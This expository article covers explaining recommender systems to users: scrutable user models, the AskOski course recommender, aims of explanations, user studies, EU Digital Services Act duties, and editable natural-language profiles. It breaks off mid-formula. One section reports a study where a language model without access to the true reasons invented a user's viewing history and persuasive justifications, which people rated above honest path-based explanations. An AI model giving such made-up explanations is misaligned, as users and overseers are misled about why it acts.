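# Explaining recommendations to users: scrutable profiles, keyword summaries and the hidden states of neural recommenders

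## How recommenders represent users, and what scrutability means

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, university courses or news stories, by how likely a user is to want them. It needs a record of the user, which researchers call the user model. Early systems kept that record in words. Grundy, which Elaine Rich created in 1979 to suggest books, asked people questions and sorted them into "stereotypes", or classes of reader. Many current recommenders learn from behaviour instead and store the result as long lists of numbers that neither the user nor the designer can read. Researchers who work on explaining recommendations look for ways to tell users why an item appeared and what the system has inferred about them, and sometimes to let them correct those inferences.

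### From listed tastes to lists of numbers

Content-based recommendation uses the properties of items. Pandora, an online radio service, describes songs using a catalogue of 450 attributes and builds a station from songs similar to one the listener picked. Collaborative filtering uses other people's behaviour. Last.fm, another music service, compares a listener's habits with everyone else's and plays tracks that similar listeners often play, without using any information about how the tracks sound. Many services, including Netflix, combine the two methods.

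Content-based systems are easier to explain because the attribute that produced the match can serve as the explanation. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) points out that collaborative methods have been more accurate but are less intuitive to explain. The difficulty appears even in a toy version of matrix factorization, the best-known collaborative technique, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. The software predicts a rating by multiplying the user's and item's lists position by position and adding up the results.

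If each list has only two numbers, a user who likes jazz and chess might have (0.8, −0.3), a jazz documentary (0.9, 0.1) and a war film (−0.2, 0.7). The documentary scores 0.8 × 0.9 + (−0.3) × 0.1 = 0.69. The war film scores 0.8 × (−0.2) + (−0.3) × 0.7 = −0.37, so the documentary ranks higher. Training adjusts all the lists until scores like these come close to the ratings people gave.

The procedure doesn't give any position in these lists a meaning, so there is no basis for labelling the first one "jazz". Rotating every list by a right angle, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), changes the user to (0.3, 0.8), the documentary to (−0.1, 0.9) and the war film to (−0.7, −0.2), but the scores are still 0.69 and −0.37. Both sets of lists fit the ratings equally well, although the first number measures something different in each.

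An embedding is a list of numbers, learned from data, that represents an item, a word or a user. A neural network that reads a person's history in order computes a similar list, called a hidden state. At each step, the network combines the newest events with its previous hidden state, so the hidden state serves as a running summary of the history. In AskOski, a course recommender at the University of California, Berkeley, the hidden state contains 256 numbers.

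A profile is a user model that people can read. For the jazz and chess enthusiast, it might be the single line "likes: jazz, chess". A hidden state for the same person might be a list of 256 numbers beginning 0.12, −0.87, 0.03. Someone who has given up chess can delete the word from the profile, but the hidden state has no entry for chess, and what the network has learned about it may well be spread across many numbers that also encode other things. The user can still try to change the history that produced the numbers, but Balog and colleagues observe that a person whose interests have shifted would usually have to revise many old ratings before the recommendations changed much.

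### Examining a user model, and changing it

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, introduced the idea of scrutability into research on user models and teaching software. Teaching programs have long kept a model of each student's knowledge to choose the next exercise, and Kay was concerned with what students could find out about that model. In *Learner Control* (2001), Kay writes that a scrutable learner model lets the learner see both the model and the processes that led to its conclusions. Researchers call these conclusions "beliefs", meaning only that the system holds some value about the user, such as that this student has mastered fractions.

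*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives an example outside teaching. Jane's personalised electronic newspaper offers her a story about a Flipper film, and she wonders why. To answer her, the system needs to show the value it stores for her interest in such films and a record of how that value arose. Jane may have rated several children's films about animals highly, or ordered some from an online shop that passes its data to the newspaper. Kay's group built a way of storing user models that keeps the sources of information and how the system interpreted them, so that the interface can report both when Jane asks. Some of her questions would be about the rules the newspaper uses to turn interests into headlines, which are not part of the user model.

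In that article Kay defines a user model as an "individual, dynamic and explicit" model of the user. A hidden state is individual and dynamic but hard to call explicit, and this causes most of the trouble with neural recommenders.

Later definitions of scrutability added the power to change the model. *Evaluating Three Scrutability and Three Privacy User Privileges for a Scrutable User Modelling Infrastructure* (Kyriacou, Davis and Tiropanis, 2009) defines scrutability as the ability of a model's owner to inspect and alter it. Kay had already argued that the tools for inspecting a model should also let the user correct it. She imagined what-if experiments, in which a learner temporarily poses as a far more knowledgeable person to see how the teaching would change.

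Users can operate the controls of a user model without understanding what they do. Kyriacou and colleagues had 107 students try a prototype for gathering their user models from shops and social networks and passing them on to educational services. Before the trial, 89% did not know what scrutability meant. All of them were able to add a model to their collection and export one, but when asked what these actions would lead to, only 77% of responses for adding and 60% for exporting were successful. A later handbook chapter on AI in education, *Scrutable AIED* (2023), ties scrutability to the effort a learner must invest to understand how a system works. On that view, a model that takes a user a month of study to decipher is less scrutable than one that takes a minute.

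### Transparency, justification and control

Several neighbouring words overlap with scrutability, and authors do not use them consistently. Balog and colleagues set three requirements for a recommender, which make a convenient map:

- Explainability: the system reveals to users how it understands their preferences in general.
- Transparency: what it reveals faithfully represents the reasoning behind the recommendations.
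- Scrutability: users have a direct and meaningful way to revise their model.

Their notion of scrutability centres on revising the profile, while Kay's began with examining it. Kay also wanted an account of how the system gets from evidence to conclusion, which they class as transparency. They apply explainability to the user's tastes as a whole, whereas most work on explanation gives a reason for a single recommended item.

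An example from Balog and colleagues shows how the terms differ. Their system writes a summary of a person's taste in films, which might include a line such as "You dislike films tagged 'adventure' unless they are also tagged 'thriller'." This line makes the user model explainable because it puts an inferred preference into words. The line is also transparent if a weight for "adventure" actually lowers those films in the ranking. But if a neural network did the ranking and a separate program wrote the line afterwards because it sounded reasonable, the line is only a justification, meaning a plausible reason that need not describe how the recommendation was made. Balog and colleagues write that contemporary recommenders often provide only justifications, either because the real algorithm is too complex to describe or because the provider wants to protect it.

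The line is scrutable, in their sense, if the user can delete it and the recommendations change as a result. Transparency does not guarantee this, because a company could publish an honest account of its reasoning and give users no way to dispute it.

Control is broader still, because users can have it without learning anything about the model. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (Pardos, Fan and Jiang, 2018), which presents AskOski, describes a panel of options where students can restrict the list to one department or to courses with open seats. They can also switch off the personalised ordering, so that courses appear alphabetically. A student who does this overrules the system's beliefs without finding out what they were. This is useful when the recommendations are bad, but any wrong belief will still be there when the student switches personalisation back on.

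### Why neural networks pose a different problem

A rule-based system stores its beliefs about the user in words from the start. Tutor3, a web-based teaching program from the University of Sydney, is a very simple example. A student answers a few questions, such as whether the goal is to learn the material or to revise it. The lesson's author marks certain passages with the answer a student must have given to see them. When the page loads, the program inserts or removes those passages according to the student's answers. A link at the foot of the page, "How was this page adapted to you?", opens a view with the inserted text in green and the removed text in red. Students who dislike the result can change their answers.

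The same holds for systems that estimate a student's mastery of named skills. Some display the estimates on a panel that Kay calls a skillometer. Pardos and colleagues argue that letting users examine the system's model of them in such cases is a "policy decision" and poses little technical difficulty. The designers already have a table with readable labels and need only decide whether to show it.

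This is right about the engineering, but openness has proved harder than it suggests. In *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization of AH?* (2003), where AH stands for adaptive hypertext, the Sydney researchers tested Tutor3 on five people. All five understood that their answers drove the adaptation, but only one found the link to the explanation unaided. Three needed help, and the fifth saw the explanation because a browser fault opened it. One participant never worked out how to return to the questions and change an answer. The sample is small, but a field trial of the first version also suggests that few people examine the adaptation. Of 113 students who registered, 29% explored the adaptive features, and 27% of those, about nine people, checked what the program had put in or left out. If readers have this much trouble with a model made of a few plain answers, putting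 what a neural network has inferred about them into words cannot be the whole solution.

A neural recommender's hidden state has to be interpreted before users can scrutinise it. If a university showed its students the 256 numbers that represent each of them, the students would learn nothing from them. Pardos and colleagues write that the attributes a network infers about a user are often not explicit anywhere in it, so it is unclear which beliefs there are to scrutinise.

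They trained versions of the AskOski network with and without each student's declared major as an input. The major made practically no difference. On average, the network's ten most probable courses included 33.62% of the courses a student went on to take when it had the major, and 33.66% when it did not. They suggest this is probably because the major can quickly be inferred from the sequence of courses. If so, the network without that input still represents something very close to "this student is a chemist", although no field in it has that name and deleting the declared major from the database would not remove it.

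### AskOski

Pardos and colleagues built AskOski from Berkeley's enrolment records for autumn 2008 to autumn 2016. The data cover 108,033 undergraduates in 265 majors and contain 2.2 million enrolments in 9,714 lecture courses. Each record gives the semester, an anonymous student number, the student's major and type of entry (new or transfer), the course and the grade. A course counts only if the student was still enrolled at the end of the semester. There are no ratings, so the models have to infer preferences from the courses students took. A student may have skipped a course because they disliked it or because they had never heard of it.

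Two separate models learn from these records. The first is a skip-gram model, a technique originally developed for words. It gives each course an embedding of 229 numbers, and courses that students take in similar contexts end up close together. AskOski uses these embeddings to list alternatives to a course the student has in mind. The second model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a student's history one semester at a time, updates its hidden state of 256 numbers, and estimates how likely the student is to take each course next semester. The final calculation can also include the student's major, type of entry and latest grade average. AskOski presents the ten most probable courses as personal suggestions.

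Users can query the course embeddings with ordinary arithmetic, which makes the embedding model somewhat scrutable from the outset. The recurrent network applies repeated non-linear transformations, so similar arithmetic on its hidden state has no guaranteed meaning.

The network is hard to interpret, but overall it predicted students' courses more accurately than a simple popularity rule. Pardos and colleagues measured Recall@10, the share of a student's actual courses that appear among the system's top ten predictions. For autumn 2016, a semester that the network had not seen in training, it reached 34.59%, about 11 percentage points above the 23.45% reached by recommending whatever was most popular within the student's major. The popularity rule is about as readable as a recommender can be, since its reason always has the form "students in your major take this". The network's advantage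 was greatest in a student's second to fourth semesters, perhaps because students are then meeting general requirements before they declare a major. In the small business and environmental design programmes, the popularity rule did as well or better, so these figures give no reason to use an unreadable model there.

When twenty students tried an early version of the recommender in 2017, some asked for reasons behind the suggestions. In response, Pardos and colleagues set out to show what the network had inferred about a student and how it placed students relative to one another. They deferred explaining why the network made an inference and letting students change one inside the network, so their attempt covers only part of what scrutability has come to mean.

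Shao, Guo and Pardos (2021), in *Degree Planning with PLAN-BERT*, replaced the 2018 system's recurrent network with a transformer, which relates all the items in a sequence to one another directly instead of carrying a single summary forward. Their model also accepts courses that a student hopes to take. On 15 million enrolments at 20 institutions, it predicted more accurately than earlier models, including a recurrent one, and including a few of these future courses improved its predictions substantially. PLAN-BERT powers the version of AskOski that Chau, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested with students in *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation*. A transformer's internal numbers are also unlabelled, so the user model is no easier to read than the recurrent network's.

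## Why users ask for explanations and what explanations do

### What twenty students asked for

In the summer of 2017, Pardos and colleagues recruited twenty Berkeley undergraduates through campus flyers and student mailing lists, offering each a $15 gift card for a one-hour session with an early version of AskOski. Pardos and a representative of the registrar's office ran the sessions and told the students that their comments could still shape the system. The students answered questions about how they chose courses, used the recommender for twenty minutes, rated it, and then discussed what they liked and disliked. This version offered personalized suggestions and alternatives to a chosen course, but did not explain why it recommended them.

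The students rated AskOski moderately well. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 4.25 to the statement that they would use it in future and 3.85 to the statement that they would recommend it to a peer. They agreed less strongly that it gave them information they couldn't find elsewhere, or that it made them more comfortable with planning their enrolment (3.55 each). They already had plenty of other sources, and valued Berkeleytime, a site that shows grade distributions and enrolment rates, at 3.44 out of 4 and academic advisers at 2.24.

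In open-ended comments, students asked for an explanation of why the suggested classes were similar to ones they had already taken, and this request led to the work on the network's hidden state. They also asked for links to course descriptions, "so that we could verify for ourselves" how similar the courses were. A description gives students evidence about a course that they can judge without knowing anything about the network. The developers added the links soon afterwards, but explanations were much harder to provide.

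Twenty students are enough to discover that some want explanations, but too few to show how common that wish is. If one student in ten would raise a certain complaint, a random group of twenty will contain at least one of them about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if five of the twenty asked for reasons, the share among all students could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, and Pardos and colleagues print representative comments without counting how many students made each one. The average ratings are also imprecise. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, an average of 3.55 from twenty people would have a margin of error of nearly half a point either way.

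These calculations also assume a random sample, but the students were paid volunteers. One of the system's developers was in the room during the study. Nobody saw a version with explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations would have made AskOski more useful. Later Berkeley experiments tested that directly.

### Seven aims that can pull apart

A student who asks "why this course?" might want to know how the software works, whether to trust it, or whether the course is any good. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, distinguish seven aims that an explanation can serve. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

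| Aim | Definition | Example for a course recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "We compare your past courses with other students' enrolments" |
| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | "You seem to like chemistry. Not true? Remove it" |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "Four of our last ten suggestions were courses you took" |
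| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Weekly proofs, no programming, one long essay" |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "The most popular course in your major" |
| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | "Like Statistics 20, but with less theory" |
| Satisfaction | Increase ease of use or enjoyment | A reason in friendly, readable wording |

Scrutability in this list means only the power to object, which is narrower than Kay's idea of examining the model and its evidence. In *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) use the word in a third sense, for how closely explanations correspond to recommendations, so that different explanations should accompany different recommendations. They also sort the aims by whose interests they serve. Effectiveness serves users, persuasiveness serves providers such as the sellers on a shopping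 site, and transparency and scrutability serve the model's developers, who need to debug it.

Some of the aims are independent of each other. The explanation "It is a funny comedy" can help someone choose a film even when the system picked it by comparing users and had no information about its genre, so an explanation can be effective without being transparent. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on how much confidence users have in the workings they are shown.

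The most persuasive explanation may not help a user decide well. Suppose a student would rate a statistics course 3 out of 7 after taking it. If she hears only that it is the most popular course in her major, she may expect a 6 and enrol. If she hears that it consists of weekly proofs and uses no real data, she may expect a 3 and choose something else. The second explanation informs her better, but a provider that judges explanations by enrolments or clicks will keep the first because it is more persuasive.

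### Which explanations persuade, and which inform

The best-known experiment on persuasion is in Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl's *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They asked 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommender run at the University of Minnesota, to imagine that they had a free evening and that the site had recommended a film. Each user saw 21 such recommendations, each with a different explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go and see the film.

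Recommendations with no further information averaged about 4.5. The most convincing explanation, at 5.25, was a plain bar chart of how the user's "neighbours", people with similar tastes, had rated the film, grouped into good, middling and bad. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time in the past scored 5.19, even though it contained no information about the film. Giving the film's overall average rating was less convincing than giving no explanation, at 3.94. Tintarev and Masthoff note that naming a favourite actor or actress was strongly persuasive, but that responses varied widely, probably because some people care about actors much more than others do.

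All these scores measure people's intention to see a film, not whether they would have been glad they saw it. Herlocker and colleagues also tried explanations on the live site. Most users who answered a survey wanted to keep the explanations, but the researchers could not establish that explanations led to better choices of film.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, measured that more directly. A user rates an item from the explanation alone, tries the item, then rates it again. The explanation's error is the first rating minus the second. In the statistics example above, the popularity line produces an error of 6 − 3 = +3 and the description produces 3 − 3 = 0. By this measure, a good explanation leads to a first rating that still holds after the user tries the item, whether or not they end up wanting it.

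Errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. If an explanation makes one book look three points too good and another three points too bad, the average error is zero, even though the explanation misled the reader both times. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the first and second ratings were correlated. Tintarev and Masthoff also averaged the absolute errors, which gives three in this example.

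Bilgic and Mooney used LIBRA, a book recommender, and compared three explanations:

- Keyword: words from the book's description that matched what the system had learned about the user's tastes.
- Neighbour: a bar chart of similar users' ratings, the format that had persuaded people best in the MovieLens experiment.
- Influence: the books the user had rated earlier that contributed most to this recommendation.

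In the second experiment, the researchers hid each book's title and author so that readers had only the explanation to go on, then had them read online reviews instead of the book. The neighbour chart, which had been the best format for persuading people to see a film in the first experiment, was the worst guide here and led people to overrate the books. Keyword and influence explanations gave readers a more accurate idea of how much they would like the books. The sample was small, at 34 people, and reading reviews is a rough substitute for reading a book, but the result is a good reason not to treat persuasiveness as a sign that an explanation is useful.

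Overrating is probably the worse kind of error. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that users considered explanations that oversold an item less helpful than ones that undersold it, and that they minded overselling more when the purchase was expensive. A course is more like an expensive purchase, such as a camera, than like a film, because a student who overrates a course may spend a semester in it before realizing the mistake.

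Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments, three on films and one on cameras, to test the expectation that explanations inform people better when they mention what those people care about. Each analysis included between 33 and 48 participants. The items were chosen at random, without running a recommender, to see how explanations worked for bad items as well as good ones. Some participants read a general description, such as a film's genre and average rating. Others read one that the software had tailored to preferences they had entered beforehand, for example by naming a favourite actor in the cast or warning that the film belonged to a genre they didn't want to see.

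Personalisation made the explanations less effective, although it may have made them more satisfying, so users' liking for an explanation is poor evidence that it helped them. In the first two film experiments, the general descriptions did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the second experiment, participants who read personalised descriptions also declined to guess how much they would like the film in 15.2% of cases, against 4.3% for the general ones. Participants in the last experiment watched the films, so the result does not rest only on reviews. A likely reason personalisation made the explanations less effective is that a sentence about a favourite actor takes the place of a more informative one.

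### Explanations written without the facts

Liking a reason is also poor evidence that it is true. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, presented in September 2026, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues had people rate explanations written by a language model that had no access to the true reasons.

Their film recommender follows links in a graph of users, films, actors, genres and so on, so each recommendation comes with the path that led to it. One path runs from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama film" and on to *Dark Water*. Such paths are unusually helpful for explaining recommendations because they give the reason in readable form. The researchers gave a language model different amounts of information and asked it to explain each recommendation in a short paragraph. When they gave it no information about the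 user, it made up a viewing history or a fondness for some genre.

The team then recruited participants online and kept the 216 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw eight explanations, all from one of five conditions, and rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements. These covered satisfaction, transparency, persuasiveness, the quality of the recommendation itself, whether the explanation helped them understand why the film had appeared, and whether it would help them notice wrong recommendations.

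| What the language model received, besides the film's title | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A note that the user is a layperson, and the goal of making the system transparent | 3.63 |
| The same note and goal, plus films the user had watched | 3.57 |
| The note about the layperson, plus films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| Films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| The path that produced the recommendation | 3.12 |

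Participants gave their highest ratings to explanations from a model that was told to make the system transparent, even though it had no information about the system or the user. They gave their lowest ratings to the only explanations that drew on the actual path. In the three conditions between them, the model knew some of the user's films but not how the recommender had used them, so it could at best produce a plausible justification.

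The explanations drawn from the path gave the true reason, but they may have been rated lower partly because they were short and unimpressive, so the result does not establish that people prefer falsehoods. These explanations averaged barely more than one sentence, and across the whole study longer explanations got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46), as did texts that a standard readability formula marked as harder. An explanation such as "you watched a drama, and this is a drama" is honest, but few people would find it satisfying. The participants also disagreed a great deal with one another.

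Errors were also hard to spot because the participants were judging recommendations made for somebody else. A person who has never seen a Western would notice an explanation that cited their love of Westerns, but a stranger couldn't tell it was false. Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge that people might catch false claims more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. That would only help users catch false statements about their tastes. Someone who does love Westerns still can't tell whether that affected the recommendation without tests on the model itself.

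Across the five conditions, participants agreed most strongly (3.78) with the statement that the explanation would help them identify when the recommendations were wrong, even though most of the explanations they read came from a model that had not seen how the recommender worked. A designer who relied on a questionnaire to establish scrutability would have been badly misled.

### Explaining one recommendation or the whole system

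Most of the explanations so far are local, meaning they give a reason for one recommended item. A global explanation describes how the system chooses in general. The AskOski students had received a short global explanation. Their instructions said that the suggestions were based on their own course history and on past students' enrolments, and that courses could count as similar because students often took them together or as alternatives. Some students still wanted to know why particular classes resembled the ones they had taken.

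*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues, compares the two kinds of explanation in Semantic Sanity, which recommends computer-science papers. The system is fairly easy to interpret because it learns a weight for each of some 15,000 terms and scores a paper by adding up its weighted terms. The global explanation lists the 80 terms most related to the user's feed. The local explanation shows two to four terms that contributed most to a given paper's score. Each term's contribution is its weight multiplied by a measure of how characteristic the term is of that paper. If "covid" has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.5 in the paper, it contributes 0.45. A term with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, so the system would be much less likely to show it.

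Users could also raise or lower the terms they saw. The most accurate local explanations tend to repeat the same few terms, which leaves users little to adjust, so the designers added some randomness to vary them. This made the explanations slightly less accurate but gave users more terms to adjust.

In the main exploratory study, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their own. Fifteen tried the local and global explanations one after the other, and the other fifteen had both together. No difference was significant after the standard correction for running many tests, some of which can look significant by chance. Before correction, those who had both explanations together were more confident that they could explain how the system should change when the feed was off target (p = 0.015 against global alone, 0.030 against local alone).

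Some of the comments are more informative than the statistics. One participant saw in the global list that the system was favouring one author, then reduced that author's influence. Another used a local explanation to find out why a surprising but welcome paper had appeared, to get more like it. Nine of the 30 said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said anything similar about the global list. The layout may have been partly responsible, since the two shared a sidebar.

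A second study, again with 30 researchers, used prepared feeds with known faults. One feed was supposed to cover misinformation on social media but gave too much weight to the coronavirus, so it ranked papers on other kinds of misinformation far too low. Participants had to pick out irrelevant papers and predict which of three papers the system would rank last. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how well they did. This time, having both explanations did not make people more confident that they could say how the system should change. On the coronavirus-heavy feed, people with both explanations took longer than people with the global list alone. A follow-up with time limits gave no sign that any arrangement helped people spot errors better.

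Radensky and colleagues leave the choice between local and global explanations open. Their participants could judge a paper from its title and abstract, so they may not have needed an explanation at all. Students choosing among unfamiliar courses, or users of a system that has no readable weights to list, are in a different position. The participants' comments suggest using global explanations to expose biases that run through the whole feed and local ones to explain surprising recommendations.

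### What EU law requires platforms to explain

European law has so far mainly required global explanations. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires platforms that use recommender systems to set out the "main parameters" of those systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Platforms must explain why they suggest certain information to the user and include at least the most significant criteria. According to *Recommender Systems*, an online guide to the Act, they must also give the reasons for the relative importance of those criteria. The duty is not confined to very large platforms, as Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses, but the Act exempts micro and small enterprises.

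Platforms must also describe any options users have to change or influence the main parameters. If a platform offers several ways to order content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. Article 27 does not require platforms to create such options, but Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

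A company could meet the disclosure duty by telling every user, in the same paragraph, that it ranks videos by how likely a user is to watch them, that it estimates this mainly from viewing history and the behaviour of similar users, and that recent viewing counts for more because tastes change. Article 27 does not require the company to give a reason for each video. Nor does it entitle users to see or correct what the system has inferred about them, though EU data-protection law gives them separate rights over their personal data. If Jane, the newspaper reader who wondered about the Flipper story, asked such a platform her question, Article 27 would entitle her to the general paragraph and any switches the platform offers, but not to the stored value for her interest in animal films or the record of where that value came from.

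The Act leaves fairly open how all this is presented. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 44 requires the European Commission to support voluntary standards for choice interfaces and for presenting the main parameters of different types of recommender. Wording matters a good deal for a neural recommender, because its designers can name its input data and the behaviour it learns to predict, but not the criteria it uses to get from one to the other.

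## User profiles that people can read and edit

A readable profile could let Jane, the newspaper reader, see and correct the interest in animal films that the system has stored for her. But a few sentences hold less information than hundreds of ratings. Researchers have measured how much accuracy is lost as a result and, more recently, whether editing the text actually changes the recommendations.

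### How ratings become statements about tags

Balog and colleagues built a film recommender that uses ratings and tags, the short labels that MovieLens users attach to films, such as "twist ending" or "australia". It rescales the ratings to between −1 (dislike) and 1 (like). A person's preference for a tag is the average of their rescaled ratings for films with that tag, so someone who has rated twenty films tagged "horror" at an average of −0.6 has a preference of −0.6 for "horror".

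An average like this hides exceptions, so the model also gives weights to pairs of tags. Suppose four of the twenty films are also comedies and the person rated those four at an average of 0.4. The weight for the pair is the pair's average minus the weight for horror alone: 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0. A template turns the two weights into a sentence saying the person doesn't like films tagged "horror" unless they are also tagged "comedy", and gives an example from the films the person has rated. Other templates use "especially if" or plain "if". The designers stopped at pairs because people can easily say what sort of science fiction they like, but would find it odd to be asked what sort of science fiction about space exploration they like.

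With more than 5,000 tags available, the model could produce far more statements than anyone would read. It keeps a tag only if the person has rated enough films that carry it and a statistical test shows that their average differs from zero. It then multiplies three numbers to decide how useful each statement is:

- Coverage: the share of the person's rated films that have the tag or the share that lack it, whichever is smaller. A tag on 95% of the films tells them apart no better than a tag on 5%.
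- Significance: how many standard errors the average lies from zero, up to a maximum of two.
- Strength: the size of the weight, ignoring its sign.

If the person has rated 100 films, "horror" scores 0.2 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.24. A tag on only three films, with an average of 0.9, scores at most 0.03 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.054. The model picks the most useful statement and then recalculates coverage, counting only films that the chosen statements don't cover, so "gore" adds little once "horror" is in the profile. The main version stops after five statements.

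### From statements to a ranking

The same weights produce the recommendations. Each film's score is

popularity + Σ w × log P(tag | film) over liked tags − Σ w × log P(tag | film) over disliked tags,

where w is the size of the weight and P(tag | film) is an estimate of how well the tag fits the film. A film without the tag still gets a small probability.

If one film in ten carries the "horror" tag and the smoothing parameter is 1, the formula gives P = 0.1 for a film with the tag and about 0.009 for one without it. For the person with a weight of −0.6, the tag lowers a film's score by 0.6 × log(0.1/0.009), or about 1.44. The popularity term can outweigh this penalty. Among 1,000 users, a film that 500 people liked scores about 2.28 more than one that 50 liked, if equal numbers disliked them. A hit horror film would therefore rank above an obscure drama, even though the profile shows that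 this person doesn't like horror.

A user can revise the model by changing a tag's weight to 1 or −1, or by removing the tag. Changing −0.6 to −1 raises the penalty to about 2.40, just enough to put the horror film below the drama. Removing a tag sets its weight to zero. If the profile wrongly says that someone likes horror, deleting that sentence makes the system treat horror films like any others, so a person who wants no more horror needs a negative weight instead.

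The sentences also omit the weights used in the ranking, as Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*. The wording is "don't like" whether the weight is −0.2 or −1.

### What the readable model costs

The readable model was clearly less accurate than the best opaque models on a standard benchmark. Balog and colleagues hid a fifth of the ratings of 1,000 MovieLens users and measured how well each system ranked the hidden films, using NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a user's favourites are near the top. The readable model scored 0.228, the best opaque model scored 0.359, and recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 0.214. These figures understate every system's performance because unrated films count as failures, and users had never rated 77% to 85% of the films in these three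 systems' top tens.

To get around that problem, the researchers recruited 122 people online, collected ratings of at least 20 films from each, and later asked them to rate 20 recommended films.

| System | NDCG over the top ten |
|---|---|
| Most popular films | 0.628 |
| Best opaque model from the benchmark | 0.511 |
| Five readable statements, without popularity | 0.499 |
| Five readable statements, with popularity | 0.643 |
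| All the statements the model could generate, with popularity | 0.670 |

The readable model with popularity beat the opaque one here, but so did an unpersonalised list of popular items. Without popularity, five statements did about as well as the opaque model. Restricting the system to the five statements that users could see, rather than letting it also use the hidden ones, lowered its score by 0.027 with popularity included and by 0.149 without it. The loss from making the model readable in this study therefore depends heavily on how much the system relies on popularity.

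Many statements that followed correctly from people's ratings still seemed wrong to them. Participants accepted 57% of the statements about single tags and 34% of those about pairs. In about a third of cases they accepted only the example, agreeing for instance that they liked *The Princess Bride* but not that they liked "action". Tags may describe films badly, or a person may like a film for reasons that none of its tags capture.

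The researchers then replaced the rejected statements with the next ones in line. NDCG rose from 0.643 to 0.645 with popularity and fell from 0.499 to 0.484 without it, and neither difference was statistically significant. The corrections changed the model, but there is no good evidence that they improved the recommendations, likely in part because nobody had checked the replacement statements. The system also didn't use the statements people had confirmed.

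### Do people benefit from looking and adjusting?

Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, separated the effects of seeing how a system works from those of controlling it. Their 267 participants used TasteWeights, which recommends bands that a person's Facebook friends like. It weights each friend by how much their tastes overlap with the user's, and scores a band by adding up the weights of the friends who like it. A band liked by two friends, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, scores 0.9.

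The researchers randomly assigned participants to adjust the weights of the bands they liked, the weights of their friends, or nothing. Afterwards, some participants saw only a list of ten recommendations, while others saw a graph linking the bands they liked to their friends and their friends to the recommendations.

Both the graph and the controls made the system easier to understand, according to the participants' questionnaires. Seeing the graph raised satisfaction by about 0.41 standard deviations. Adjusting friends' weights raised understanding by 0.58, and adjusting bands' weights raised it by 0.39, though the second result was not quite statistically significant. Knijnenburg and colleagues conclude that understanding makes people feel in control, which makes the recommendations seem better and leaves people more satisfied. They randomised only the graph and the controls, so they inferred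 these effects from a statistical model of the questionnaire answers.

The ratings were less encouraging. On a five-star scale, recommendations averaged 3.27 when people adjusted nothing, 3.15 after they adjusted bands and 3.38 after they adjusted friends. The difference between adjusting bands and adjusting friends was significant but small. People can evidently feel in control without getting much better recommendations. Participants also had to adjust these settings before they saw the recommendations, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone sees a bad recommendation, finds the cause and fixes it.

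Radlinski and colleagues cite a study of early information-filtering systems, which matched incoming documents to keyword profiles. Users who could edit their profiles were unable to improve the results much. Radlinski and colleagues suspect that the keywords were part of the problem, and think such findings should be re-examined now that software handles ordinary language better. Their suspicion seems plausible, since people can know that they want fewer stories about a subject without knowing which words the system uses to find them.

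### Profiles in ordinary language

The 2022 proposal goes well beyond tags. A system would write a short description of the user's tastes, let the user edit it freely, and recommend items from the description alone. Radlinski and colleagues illustrate this with a user who likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Persona* but dislikes *The Hangover*. The system's draft includes a dislike of romantic comedies. The user explains that they actually object to drunken behaviour and young people's antics, and would welcome more refined romantic comedies. The recommendations then include *Roman Holiday*.

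A list of ratings couldn't easily express that correction. Free text can also record what people would like to watch in future, rather than what they have watched. People could take the text to another service, too. The proposal depends on the text being short enough to check, but a short text can't list every film a person has seen, and most people want recommendations for films that are new to them. People may also describe tastes that their choices contradict.

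Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2025), in *TEARS*, tested how much information a recommender loses when it relies on a written summary of a user's tastes. They had a language model write each summary in about 170 words, based on up to 50 ratings and without naming titles. One neural network turned the summary into an embedding. A second network, which was a conventional opaque recommender, turned the user's ratings into an embedding of the same length.

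Training pushes the two embeddings for each user towards each other. Each network produces an average and a spread for every position in its embedding, and the training penalty adds up the squared differences between the two networks' averages and between their spreads. If the averages are (0.8, −0.3) from the ratings and (0.6, −0.1) from the text, and the spreads are equal, the penalty is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The system then mixes the embeddings:

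mixture = α × text embedding + (1 − α) × ratings embedding

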